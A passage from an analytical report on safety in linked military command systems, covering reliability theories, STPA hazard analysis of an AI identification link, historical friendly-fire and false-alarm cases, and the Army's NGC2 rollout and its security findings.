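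Air traffic control achieved its record with long training, stable teams and fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. Controllers worked far from the limits of safety, while carrier crews had high turnover and worked close to those limits. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers, still uses Weick and Sutcliffe's five habits to describe its members' work, and attributes much of the reliability to people who can adapt. However, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a study of air traffic control, found a gap between the theory and practice.

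### What the habits depend on

Each habit works only under certain conditions, and war or AI can remove them.

| Habit | How it helps when events move fast | What it needs | What could remove that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority moves to whoever has the knowledge | Nobody loses time asking permission | A safe action that the local crew can take | Combat, where waiting can also cost lives |
| Overlapping checks | Someone can catch an error before it takes effect | Checkers with separate evidence | A fused picture that gives every checker the same evidence |
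| Constant training | Crews recognise trouble without having to work it out | Frequent practice on familiar equipment | Rare events and frequent software changes |
| Attention to small errors | Faults come to light before they combine | People who can tell that an output is wrong | Software whose wrong answers look like its right ones |

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of both schools. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that a deckhand on an aircraft carrier has authority only to call off a landing, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic around the ship. Calling off a landing is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A missile battery is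 more like the airport, because holding fire may spare a friendly aircraft or let an attacker through.

Stable technology matters too. Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. In the 1980s the Navy still recorded data from sophisticated radars in grease pencil, and it usually changed a procedure only after a unit had shown that the new one worked better. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Nobody understands a large machine-learning model that well, and an update can change its behaviour overnight.

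The carrier study also gives an early warning about software that tries to represent a whole organisation. Carl Vinson's crew tried to introduce ZOG, a computer system that was not modern AI. For it to work as intended, someone had to enter almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran. The researchers considered this nearly impossible without a special effort, because much of that knowledge existed only in the crew's habits. A command network that relies on recorded data also lacks this kind of knowledge.

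Carrier crews also get far more practice than most weapon crews. One deployment involves 8,000 to 10,000 landings, while an air-defence crew may never fire at a real missile. Simulators help, but only with events that somebody thought to simulate. Rare use also makes safety hard to prove. A record of 1,000 engagements without a mistaken shot would statistically rule out only error rates above about three in 1,000.

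The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in war. They also described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is slow to admit it is not ready.

Leveson and colleagues found one military programme that has kept safety first for decades. SUBSAFE, in the US nuclear navy, deals only with keeping submarine hulls watertight and recovering from flooding. In the programme's first 45 years, the Navy did not lose a submarine through a hull failure. But flooding always ruins the mission as well, so safety and the mission rarely conflict. Avoiding shots at friendly aircraft is a similarly narrow aim, but it does conflict with the mission, because each extra check gives a real attacker more time.

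The researchers chose organisations for their good records and did not study any that had the same habits and still had accidents, so they could not show that the habits caused the good records. Roberts later wrote in *Organizing for Reliability* that the groups in the original research were parts of larger organisations and "not necessarily representative" of the whole. Flight operations, for example, are one part of a carrier, which is itself part of a task force.

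Good habits can also disappear quickly. A 2003 article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation gives the example of the submarine Greeneville, which sank a Japanese ship in 2001. Crew members whose jobs required them to question their captain did not, and the article describes a highly reliable culture becoming unreliable within hours.

### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson and colleagues criticise Perrow for placing whole industries on his chart of complexity and coupling. Two nuclear plants can differ greatly in both, because engineers choose much of each. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some placements from how often accidents happened. The critics add that nuclear weapons and airliners, which Perrow placed among the most dangerous designs, have had very few accidents of the kind he feared. This record counts less against Perrow than it seems to,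 because he never claimed that normal accidents were frequent.

Their deeper objection is that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although no part had failed. As it descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. More reliable parts, or a second copy of the same software, would not have prevented the crash.

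Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Engineers begin with safety constraints, conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then ask who or what enforces each constraint, from software and operators up to managers and regulators. Accidents happen when that enforcement is inadequate, whether or not any component has failed.

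Every controller, human or automatic, needs a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls. This might be an officer's belief about what is in the sky or a set of values stored in a computer. If feedback is missing, late or wrong, the model stops matching reality, and an action that seems sensible may be dangerous. When several controllers share a task, each may also assume that another is handling it.

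Leveson's team used STAMP in a safety assessment of a US missile defence system and in a study of NASA's plans to return to the Moon. In the NASA study, a simulation showed that pushing engineers to work faster would make the design much less safe and, because of extra rework, shorten the schedule by less than 2 per cent. These projects show that people can apply the method to very large systems, but not whether accidents became rarer afterwards.

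### A hazard analysis of one AI link

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. An invented example shows its four steps. Suppose an army missile battery and an air force control centre track aircraft separately. An AI link merges their tracks, gives each aircraft an identity and sends that identity to the battery's display. The battery officer decides whether to fire.

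The analysts define two losses to prevent: the battery destroys a friendly or civilian aircraft, or an attacker destroys the base. One hazard is that the display shows a friendly aircraft as hostile while the officer is free to fire. The matching constraint is that the link must never show an aircraft as hostile while either service has current evidence that it is friendly.

The analysts draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and what feedback each controller receives. They find two gaps in the feedback. The battery officer cannot see the evidence for an identity, and the air force controller cannot see which identities the link has sent to the battery.

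**Look for unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each action in turn and ask how it could cause a hazard. For the action "send an identity to the battery", STPA prompts four questions:

| How could the action be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The link sends no correction after a helicopter gives a valid IFF reply |
| It happens when it should not | The link labels a friendly helicopter hostile |
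| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The correct identity arrives after the officer has fired |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An old "friendly" label stays on a track that now belongs to a different aircraft |

Designers can work out in advance how each accident could happen. Suppose a friendly helicopter takes off on a new route. The air force controller enters the change immediately, but the link imports flight plans only every ten minutes. Three minutes after the last import, the battery's radar detects the helicopter. The link finds no matching flight plan and labels the aircraft hostile, and the label could stay wrong until the next import, seven minutes later. The display also shows "two sources", but both reports come from the battery's own radar, one of them relayed back by the air force centre. The officer then has good reason to fire on a friendly helicopter,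 even though every component meets its specification.

The analysts can now propose specific changes. The link could import flight plans as they change, show "unknown" whenever its flight data are more than a minute old, and treat reports from the same radar as one source. The air force controller could see every "hostile" label and object to it. These changes don't require another radar or a more accurate AI model.

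STPA suits AI links because analysts do not have to predict why a model will make a mistake. They can assume that any label may be wrong and ask what else would stop the shot. But they can only examine connections they know about, and the method does not estimate how likely an accident is. They also have to repeat the work when the software or the crew's practices change. Perrow could add that the air force controller's new display is another connection that could behave in unexpected ways.

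### Software built without its users

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for the causes of accidents in how software is developed. He argues that armed forces often buy dangerous software because the people who will use it have little say in its design. US defence programmes have usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users test it near the end, when basic changes cost too much.

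Ding expects this to leave crews with displays that confuse them under stress, hazards that developers missed because they did not know how crews would work, and known faults that nobody fixes. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which concluded that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage, before the software exists.

He tested the theory on four cases. Three were accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories: the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the 2017 collision between the destroyer John S. McCain and an oil tanker. He chose them to test those theories fairly. The fourth was the 2021 Kabul airlift, which used planning software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with its users. None of the cases involved modern AI.

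The McCain collision is the clearest of the accidents. The ship had touch-screen steering, and in backup mode crew members at different stations could take control of the steering. They lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship turned sharply into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died. The people who modernised the steering system had not consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use machines. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

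The case also counts against the high-reliability view that experienced operators should sometimes work around procedures. The McCain's captain often used backup mode, partly because he did not understand some automatic functions, and backup mode removed built-in safeguards. But the crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, so the software's history explains only part of what happened.

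The US military directed 2,627 flights during the operation in Kabul. The planning software began to falter under far more flights than its developers had expected. Within 12 hours Kessel Run's engineers had made several fixes, using reports from the people planning the flights. Ding takes this as evidence that close contact with users lets developers repair software quickly.

Four cases cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the risk of an accident. All four are American, and Kessel Run's success covers a single mission in which a mistake would probably have done less harm than a mistaken missile launch. The waterfall model was also the normal way to build US military software, so it must have been used for many systems that never had a serious accident. A stronger test would compare accident rates between systems built with and without early user input. Ding himself doubts that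 constant updating is right for nuclear command and control.

### The clock error at Dhahran

Ding also discusses the Patriot failure of the Gulf War, which is not one of his four cases. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time. The computer counted tenths of a second from its last restart. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. The resulting error grew to 0.0034 seconds after an hour and about a third of a second after 100 hours.

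The radar used this clock time to choose a small region of sky, called the range gate, in which to look for the missile, and ignored everything outside it. After eight hours of running, the range gate was off by 55 metres, and after 20 hours it was off by 137 metres, enough to lose a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its range gate was off by 687 metres. A restart would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

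The Army had known about the problem for two weeks:

- **11 February:** Israeli forces sent data showing that accuracy fell after eight hours of continuous use.
- **16 February:** The Army released corrected software.
- **21 February:** It warned Patriot crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that meant.
- **26 February:** The corrected software reached Dhahran, a day after the attack.

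Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place. The delay in the correction may have come both from the low priority officials gave it, as Ding argues, and from arranging transport in wartime, as Army officials told GAO.

The record also suggests, contrary to Ding's claim, that a better organisational culture could have prevented the failure. US commanders had portable devices that could record how their Patriots performed, but chose not to use them in case the recorders caused a shutdown. The Israelis used recorders and so found the fault. Army officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data but did not. Users' reports were reaching the developers, who changed the software six times during the conflict. But the effort to find out how crews were using the system and give them a clear instruction failed.

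Dhahran therefore supports the optimists in general, because people understood the fault and had a simple way to avoid it. It is less relevant to Ding's particular theory, because the fault was a conventional arithmetic error that engineers could describe exactly once they had the data. They may find it much harder to say when a machine-learning system's output stops being reliable.

### The Black Hawk shootdown and practical drift

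On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies had set up to protect Iraq's Kurds. An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar and control post, was responsible for guiding both the fighters and the helicopters. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviews the military investigations of the shootdown.

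New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* describes how the pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hind" helicopters. They did not know any friendly helicopters were in the area. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the day's tasking order had no details of the helicopter flight, and the AWACS controller did not pass the information on.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire*. He explained it by "practical drift", which his publisher defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It develops in stages:

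1. Planners write common rules for the most dangerous situation, in which every unit must act together.
2. On ordinary days the units seldom affect one another, and some of the rules seem like a nuisance.
3. Each unit adopts habits that suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and new arrivals learn the habits as if they were the rules.
4. An unusual event forces the units to act together. Each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

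By 1994 Army helicopter crews in the zone were using a different radio frequency from the fighters and a different IFF code from the one the fighters expected there. Neither difference mattered while the helicopters and fighters stayed apart. When they met, the fighters could not hear the helicopters, and the IFF check did not clearly identify them as friendly.

The case is hard for high-reliability researchers to explain, because the operation had several of the safeguards they recommend. Controllers were watching, each aircraft had IFF equipment, and two pilots flew past the helicopters to look at them. These checks overlapped, but several depended on rules that the units no longer shared. Drift also grew out of adapting procedures to suit the work, which the researchers had admired in carrier crews. Carrier crews share one deck and soon notice when someone does things differently, but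 Army and Air Force units in northern Iraq had much less daily contact, so their habits could diverge for years.

The shootdown does not fit Perrow's theory neatly either. For most of the operation the helicopters and fighters were loosely coupled, so an analyst who rated the system on an ordinary day would have called it fairly safe, but it became tightly coupled within minutes. Leveson's approach fits better, because analysts using it look for places where two controllers share a task and each may misunderstand what the other is doing.

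Standards can also slip inside the companies that build the software. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from studies of the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The paper argues that competition puts AI developers under similar pressure, and that a company can complete every required safety process while its standards slip. Its historical evidence comes from three disasters, so it shows how standards can slip but not how often they do. An armed force that buys AI software would still be unwise to treat a supplier's completed paperwork as proof that its standards have held.

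The 1994 shootdown involved no AI, but it suggests what to check before linking two services' systems. Software that applies the written rules would treat a helicopter with an out-of-date IFF code as suspicious, no matter how long its crew had used that code without trouble. The same software could compare the codes and frequencies in use each day with the written ones and report every mismatch while the units were still far apart. Whether the link prevents such an accident or hastens it would depend largely on whether someone reads those reports and has the authority to make both services act on them.

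## The case for linking systems more closely

The F-15 pilots who shot down the two Black Hawks lacked information that other people in the same operation had. Supporters of CJADC2 see accidents like this as a consequence of keeping systems apart. They argue that a well-linked force would be safer as well as faster, because more people would have the information they need in time to use it.

### What separation costs

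In *Mission (Command) Complete*, US Army captain McGiffin (2024) divides an attack into five functions: sensing a threat, passing on the information, processing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A tank can perform all five alone, but Army units and Air Force F-35 fighters cannot share data effectively with each other. The services get round such gaps with extra equipment, such as a communications payload on U-2 aircraft that connects F-22 and F-35 fighters, but each workaround adds a step. Without a good link, the unit that finds a target may also have to attack it, even when another unit is better placed.

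Separate systems are at a particular disadvantage against low-flying missiles, because a ground radar cannot detect them beyond the horizon. If an air-defence battery's radar antenna is 10 metres high, it first detects a cruise missile flying at 50 metres when the missile is about 42 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile arrives in less than three minutes. If another service has a similar radar 100 kilometres further out on the missile's path and shares the track immediately, the battery has more than nine minutes. The closer link creates slack, which commanders can use to check the track or lose by ordering crews to fire sooner.

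Linked batteries can also divide targets between them. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, says the US Missile Defense System relies on its parts working together, both to fight and to use interceptors efficiently. Two batteries that don't share tracks may both fire at the same missile, or each may leave it to the other. Drone swarms make coordination harder. If 40 drones arrive within five minutes, a new one arrives every seven or eight seconds, which is too fast for crews to divide up targets by telephone.

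The safety argument for closer links is mainly about protecting friendly forces. The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and found that the batteries had been isolated. After a large Army exercise in July 2026, Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that "what really worked was the common visualization". Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that he meant being able to see where his own soldiers were and where the division believed the enemy to be.

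Army leaders also consider delay a danger. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), an announcement at the end of that exercise, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called moving too slowly a bigger risk to national security than moving too fast. In his view, the side that can find a target, process the data and strike fastest will win.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who worked on Project Maven, makes a more careful case in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. He describes the prevailing view that US forces will not succeed against China or Russia without widespread use of AI-enhanced systems. But he considers AI in command and control an advantage only if outcomes are "significantly better" than they would have been without it, and if the gain justifies passing over proven technologies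 that the same money could buy. He expects AI to improve planning sooner than it improves operations. Planners usually have more time to find a mistake, so the earliest gains may also be the safest.

### What the critics doubt

Pentagon officials have compared their goal to Uber, which matches passengers with suitable drivers. Maggie Smith, an Army cyber officer, and Jason Atwell, an intelligence analyst, criticised the comparison in a 2022 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Uber stops working when a phone has no signal or a dead battery, and in a war the enemy will be trying to cut the connection. The comparison also assumes that commanders will trust the system's advice, know how to use it and be able to act on it as conditions change. Smith and Atwell thought the Pentagon had not thoroughly examined these assumptions.

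Their main example is the 2022 attack on Viasat, a company that provided internet access across Europe through its KA-SAT satellite. As Russian forces prepared to invade, modems stopped working, including some belonging to Ukraine's defence establishment. Smith and Atwell considered a corrupted central update the most likely cause. The attack caused a common-cause failure, although it did not involve AI.

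The Viasat case is a good argument against depending on a single route, but a weaker one against linking systems, because Ukraine soon gained a second route through the Starlink satellite network. A military network with several independent routes might have lost only one of them. Smith and Atwell's other security argument is harder to answer. When systems are separate, an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically gain access to the rest.

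A working link can also endanger its users. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, notes that in Ukraine even very small radio signals have led to attacks on units within minutes. Some units will therefore have to switch off their links to survive, so they must be able to fight without them even if the enemy never jams anything.

The critics' last worry is that generals who can watch a small engagement live may start to direct it. Smith and Atwell expected this to cause either hasty decisions or long waits for approval. McGiffin also expects authority to move upwards, but he sees an opportunity in it. US forces have traditionally delegated decisions because headquarters was too far away to know what was happening. If AI gives senior commanders accurate information quickly, he argues, the intermediate layers of command become "extraneous and cumbersome",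 and autonomous weapons may begin to replace subordinate units. He wants the services to revise their doctrine before that happens, and to give tactical units more freedom than they have now. His argument assumes that the network will reliably deliver accurate information to senior commanders, which Smith and Atwell question.

### Sharing information without centralising decisions

Greg Galey (2026), a US Air Force major writing for the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, takes an intermediate position in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*. He wants the force to couple information tightly and decisions loosely. Every commander would work from the same picture, but those closest to the action could decide without asking permission. He thinks senior leaders too easily assume that because they can observe an engagement, they must make the decisions in it.

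He expects enemies to disrupt communications, and a unit that needs permission will then either stop or miss its chance. But senior commanders are reluctant to delegate unless they trust their subordinates to see the problem as they do. He argues that sharing information and intentions while the links work creates that trust, so units can still act in line with the commander's aims after the links fail.

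Galey's main historical example is the Battle of Britain in 1940. The Royal Air Force linked radar stations, human observers, filter rooms and sector stations. Reports moved quickly through the network, but the sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them. He finds a similar arrangement in the air campaign for the Normandy landings, when tactical commanders redirected fighter-bombers without waiting for higher headquarters.

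None of his cases involved AI. He regards all of the campaigns as successful and does not compare them with failed ones that shared information and delegated decisions in the same way. According to Shanahan, former Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work also drew on the Battle of Britain, using it as a model for networks supported by AI. The battle is good evidence for connecting sensors, but it cannot show how much decision-making should be left to software.

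Galey takes the idea of coupling from Perrow but applies it differently. In Perrow's theory, tight coupling means that one event forces the next before anyone can step in. Galey calls decisions tightly coupled when a unit has to wait for headquarters. That wait can be fatal in combat, but it also gives a second person the chance to notice a mistake. Delegation removes both the wait and that chance. For example, an air-defence crew that may fire at any track marked hostile does not depend on headquarters, so its decisions are loosely coupled in Galey's sense, even though its actions are tightly coupled to whatever marked the track as hostile.

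Galey would still keep some decisions central. He wants planners to write a short, explicit list of exceptions for cases with a high risk of escalation, extremely scarce assets or irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wants to add to the list would have to justify it, because if every mission counts as sensitive, every decision goes back to headquarters. The list works when people know what they are deciding. Shooting down an airliner would clearly belong on it, but a crew that has mistaken an airliner for a bomber will treat the decision as a routine engagement and not refer it upwards.

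### What the intermediate position requires

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the system being built under Anduril's lead, is meant to work even when communications are poor. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers. The transport layer carries data by radio and satellite, and the infrastructure layer stores and processes it. The data layer gives all the software a common source, and the application layer contains the tools that soldiers use. A unit that loses its connection needs several things from such a system:

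- **Local data and computing power.** The Army intends the infrastructure layer to work with or without a cloud connection.
- **More than one route.** NGC2 can use private 5G, satellites and ground links. These protect against the loss of one route, but not against a fault in the data that all of them carry.
- **A visible age on every report.** After one minute without an update, a fast aircraft may be 15 kilometres from where the display shows it.
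- **Authority agreed in advance.** Galey wants planners to define which powers pass to which unit, and under what conditions.

The network must also distinguish between permission to see a track and permission to act on it. The Pentagon is developing "data-centric security", which labels each piece of data so that software can check who may open it. But DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, quotes a broader goal from the 2022 strategy, which is that every approved partner could ideally access, view and act on data from every other partner's command systems. A label that lets an ally open a track does not determine whether the ally may fire at it, so planners would have to write separate rules for firing.

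Keeping information separate from action becomes much harder when software recommends what to do, because its recommendations can make commanders' decisions depend on one another even when nobody has given an order. Suppose three batteries face 12 drones, and the network proposes four targets for each battery. Each commander is free to refuse, but if one doubts a track and holds fire, no other battery is covering it until the software or a person reassigns it.

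Time pressure adds to the problem. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes the overall goal of AI in command and control as enabling "human decisions at machine speed". Smith and Atwell warned that commanders would have few ways to challenge a recommendation they could not inspect, and little incentive to try.

Units can share information and still decide separately how to act if they have time and some evidence of their own, as planning staffs usually do. In missile defence, units may be able to decide separately in principle but not in practice. The Army could test this by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how often units reject them, both with the links working and with the links cut.

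### Measured gains and promised ones

Air defence has some of the clearest test results. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is a network for air and missile defence. According to the Army, soldiers using it in an operational test on 2 October 2025 intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a contested environment. In *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*, Sherman (2025) calls this a key milestone. It is a measured success, but two intercepts are a small sample. A system that missed three targets out of four would still hit two in a row about once in every 16 attempts. Two intercepts also do not show how often the network would mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

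Much of the evidence that linking systems speeds up decisions at higher levels comes from commanders' own accounts. McGiffin cites General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led US Northern Command early in the COVID-19 pandemic and credited JADC2 with giving him "decision superiority". The pandemic response was a real operation, but no enemy was trying to feed the network false information or disconnect it.

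NGC2 has had more testing. According to GAO's summary of the Army test command's report on a January and February 2026 exercise, evaluators found progress in all four layers, including the AI applications, and said the system had combined data from US and allied partners. They judged the communications resilient and effective, but said the exercise had not fully stressed them. They left simulated jamming, poor connections and a review of the system's vulnerabilities for later tests. In May, the 25th Infantry Division linked sensors, weapons and airspace management from Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

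The July 2026 exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, was a harder test. About 10,000 soldiers took part at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, against a mock enemy force. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), whose title quotes Ellis's description of the system, reports that soldiers generally found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. They also said that equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data they needed.

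The Army made a stronger claim after the exercise. It announced that NGC2 had shortened the "digital kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), so that soldiers can attack more targets in less time. The announcement included no times, error rates or comparison with a division using older equipment. By Shanahan's standard, a fair test would put similar units through the same attacks with and without the new system, and count wrong identifications as well as targets hit.

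Security has been a more serious problem. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, signed an internal memo about an early version of NGC2. The memo described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Reuters story *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* quotes another passage: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The memo recommended treating the system as a "very high risk".

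Those weaknesses matter to the case for integration because the Army cannot share data safely with allies or limit the damage from an intruder if it cannot control who sees what. The Army replied that it had since reduced several of the risks. According to Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version. Both replies are plausible for software that changes so quickly, but the Army and Anduril have a stake in the system as its buyer and builder.

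By mid-2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes the checks, including code scans and risk assessments, that Army officials say each application now has to pass. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while people investigated. Isolating an application this way stops a fault from spreading, which answers part of the critics' argument about linked systems. However, a false alarm could cut soldiers off from a tool they need during a fight.

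For about a year, Anduril and Lockheed Martin tested parallel versions of the system with different Army divisions. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a single data layer, with Palantir as a partner, and gave Lockheed a role in implementing it. A single layer makes it easier for units to share data, but a failure in it could affect every division that uses it.

Audits of the wider CJADC2 effort have found that much of the linking has not happened yet. The inspector general reported in July 2025 that the United States still shared classified information with allies through separate networks. The Air Force was designing a replacement but had not clearly defined what a minimum working version had to do. During the review, the Pentagon approved a standard process for assessing the risks of such connections, which it had lacked.

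GAO's 2026 review of NGC2 found a similar gap between ambition and planning. The Army tentatively aimed to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it had no detailed schedule beyond 2027 and no estimate of the total cost. It had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026 alone. Ceder (2026) reports in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that the general responsible for fielding the system said in October 2026 that the timing would depend on resources.

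The rollout has started all the same. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reports that the Pacific-focused I Corps will be the first additional unit to receive the system under the new contract. III Armored Corps in Texas is already getting the transport and infrastructure layers, and its soldiers are handing in their old network equipment as the new sets arrive. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers still learning to use their new tablets kept maps on whiteboards as a backup.

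## How false alarms spread through the US warning network

The whiteboards at Fort Irwin gave soldiers a record that did not depend on the network. The US missile warning system had a more elaborate safeguard of the same kind. When its computers falsely reported Soviet nuclear attacks in 1979 and 1980, officers could check the reports against data straight from satellites and radars. None of these false alarms involved modern AI. Declassified documents show how far each one spread before the check against satellite and radar data stopped it.

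### Two routes for a warning

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, ran the network from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD passed warnings to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland.

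Infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent on the results. Officers at SAC could therefore check NORAD's conclusion against some of the evidence behind it. They had two kinds of evidence, because the satellites detected the heat of rocket motors and the radar tracked the missiles themselves.

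Officers discussed doubtful reports in conference calls at three levels. Duty officers held the first, a Missile Display Conference. In the second, a Threat Assessment Conference, senior commanders joined and began measures to protect the forces. The third, a Missile Attack Conference, would add the president, but nobody had ever called one. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine display conferences, about 12 a day, and another 69 about possible threats to North America. The routine conferences followed real detections of something harmless, or changes to the sensors. NORAD thought faulty equipment produced a false message only two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of such messages before June 1980.

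SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack, without waiting for a conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained why to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, like the one that crashed near Thule. It now kept them on the ground, where they could survive an attack only if their crews reacted to every warning, even those unlikely to be real.

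### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. It came from software for testing NORAD's new computers. Brown's account to Carter, which Brzezinski's military assistant William Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, gives the sequence by elapsed time. (Zbigniew Brzezinski was Carter's national security adviser.)

- **At the start:** The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and began alerting others and checking it.
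- **Within a minute:** Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to see the same thing. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none.
- **During the alert:** The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference. Ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president.
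- **Within six minutes:** Officers concluded that there was no attack.

The first line below follows the error and the second follows the evidence against it.

> Test software → NORAD's live display (unchecked) → displays at SAC and the Pentagon (automatic, unchecked) → fighters and command aircraft take off
>
> Satellites and radars → direct data to the command posts → officers see no launches → **alarm stopped**

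Evidence that the alarm was false arrived almost as quickly as the alarm itself, but aircraft still took off. Defense Secretary Harold Brown promised President Carter a review of the procedures for launching them.

Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown wrote that nobody activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. According to Bracken, missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher alert level. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the military's records, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

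The cause is uncertain too. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The computer scientist Alan Borning also described a test tape in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), and blamed human error for connecting the computer to the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls the wrong-tape story a distortion, because the test software had passed into the live display in a way nobody could explain. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

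Brown's explanation did not satisfy the White House. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called it "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Carter wrote on his copy that he should have heard about the mistake immediately.

Documents that the National Security Archive released in 2020 put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. That is compatible with Brown's figure if the 200 from submarines were only part of the simulated attack. According to a headline in the same release, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is harder to reconcile with Brown's account. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had thought the warning was very probably false, so the headline may be missing a "no".

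Brown assured Carter that the failure could not recur, because nobody would now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. But test data entered the system as real twice the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer at a radar still under test mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The organisers of the second test had followed the new rule by giving all users 72 hours' notice, and had also set up an open voice line, so everyone recognised the mistake at once and no forces reacted.

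### 3 and 6 June 1980

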